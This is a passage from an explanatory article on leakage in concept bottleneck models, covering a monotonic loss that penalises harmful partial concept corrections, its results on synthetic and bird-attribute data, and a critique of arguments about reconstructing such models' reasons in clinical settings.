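By the theorem, such harm can be arbitrarily large, but its size depends on the scale of the label. If spread counted for 1,000 units instead of ten, the squared error would increase, but wrong doses would be no more frequent. In this construction, the recommended dose is wrong for 1% of patients before and after the correction.

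The result undermines the two conditions as a guarantee, but it does not show that training with the intervention loss would produce such a model. The loss in this example would be 1, and storing the spread directly in the side channel would reduce it to 0. Espinosa Zarlenga had conceded that no property of the representation alone guarantees successful interventions, because their success also depends on the head.

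The proof also assumes that the side channel stays fixed when someone corrects a concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* drops that assumption. The covariance between concepts and side channel in its model can vary by image, so the model could in principle learn to change "no difference" to "difference" when the clinician corrects the grade.

### The monotonic loss

To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues penalise any single correction that increases the label loss. If $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, the penalty for then correcting concept $i$ is

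$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)\right].$$

A correction that raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.2 to the penalty, and one that lowers the loss adds nothing. Checking every possible sequence would take too long, so training samples a few corrections at each step. The penalty can change the head and the side channel but cannot directly change the concept predictions, because the model might otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

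The researchers first trained 10,500 models on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and 15 hidden factors. They then checked all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five concepts. Without the intervention loss or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful partial correction. The intervention loss removed, on average, the harm present after all five corrections, but it did not remove the harm from partial corrections. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

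Making the hidden factors more important to the label increased endpoint harm and the share of orders with a harmful step, but not the size of the largest partial harm.

They then tested 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes, using annotations of individual images. Each model had a side channel of 32 values, and the researchers corrected its concepts in 512 random orders. Without either extra loss, correcting every concept raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With the intervention loss, correcting every concept lowered it by 0.0019. The table gives the other main results, where concept error is the mean squared difference between predictions and annotations.

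| Training | Largest partial harm, average over models | Orders with a harmful step | Species accuracy before correction | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention loss | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| Intervention and monotonic losses | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% | 0.146 |

The monotonic loss clearly helped, but the percentages make the problem look more serious than it was. Verghese and colleagues count an order as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate step. An increase of 0.0054 lowers the typical probability of the correct species by only about half a percent. But averaging over the test images can hide large harm to some of them, and a user corrects one image at a time. The annotations also contain mistakes, so some of the harm may come from corrections that were wrong.

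The benefit of correction was just as small. With the intervention loss alone, correcting all 50 concepts raised the typical probability of the correct species by about 0.2%. Correcting every concept was therefore safe on average but had little effect, and the side channel probably determined most of the predictions. A head that ignored the named concepts would have a monotonic loss of zero, so low harm does not show that a user can influence the model.

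The intervention loss also raised concept error from 0.141 to 0.156. Because the loss replaces every predicted concept with its true value, it cannot change the concept encoder directly. But it may have led the head to give the concepts larger weights, which would strengthen the ordinary label loss's effect on the concept predictions. In that case, a regulariser meant to make leakage benign would have encouraged leakage in the named concepts. Differences in when training stopped could also explain the result, and comparing leakage scores would help to decide between the two explanations.

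Verghese and colleagues note further limits. Real users choose which concepts to correct, whereas training picks corrections at random. Some of the resulting combinations may also be implausible, such as a corrected wing colour alongside an uncorrected tail colour that never occurs with it.

### Reconstructing the model's reasons

Espinosa Zarlenga's evidence on reconstruction comes from the weights of linear heads. For each species, he listed the five largest weights in the CBM with 500 side-channel values and in an independently trained CBM. With the intervention loss, the two lists shared 4.31 entries on average. This was not significantly different from the 4.45 shared by two independently trained CBMs with different random starting points. Without the intervention loss, the two lists shared only 2.01. Lists of other lengths gave similar results.

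This shows that the intervention loss led the head's weights to rank the named concepts in much the same order as in a model without leakage, but not that those concepts determined the predictions. An input's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies. A concept that ranges from 0 to 1 with a weight of 3 can change a species' score by at most 3. A side-channel value that ranges from −20 to 20 with a weight of 0.3 can change it by 12, but would rank far lower by weight.

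Many small weights can also add up, as they did for the photograph of someone frying food. The accuracy results suggest that the side channel mattered. After enough corrections, the model identified more species than the independent model could even with every concept correct. This advantage must have come largely from outside the named concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score would test this more directly.

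Parisini and colleagues do not treat successful interventions as proof that a model is free of leakage, because interventions can also succeed on CEMs with severe leakage. Success is even less informative about leakage when a model has been trained with the intervention loss, because that training optimises the model to perform well under intervention.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concepts limit every model's explanations, including those of models that do not leak. This conflates why a patient needs a treatment with why a model recommended it. If the concept set lacks metastasis, no model's concepts can fully explain why a patient needs a certain treatment. But the clinician can still tell why a hard CBM without a side channel made its recommendation, even a wrong one, because the recommendation depends only on the concepts the clinician sees. A model that uses hidden signs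 of metastasis may be right more often, but the clinician cannot work out from the concepts how it reached its recommendation.

He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often give only partial explanations themselves. That is reasonable if the clinician knows how much is missing. Otherwise, the clinician may not know whether a strong treatment recommendation next to a low tumour grade reflects metastasis or something irrelevant, such as the scanner that produced the image.

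If the concepts are so incomplete that even a flexible head trained on the true concepts is not accurate enough, and no further annotations are available, Parisini and colleagues instead advise against using a concept-based model for that task and dataset. They are less strict about soft CBMs with a high concept weight, where some leakage may be acceptable if the model relies mainly on its concepts.

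A linear head's score is a sum, so if the model also has a side channel, a developer could display the side channel's total contribution beside those of the named concepts. The clinician would then see how much of the score the named concepts don't account for. They would still not know that this part came from signs of metastasis, but a large value would be a reason to order a scan before accepting the recommendation.
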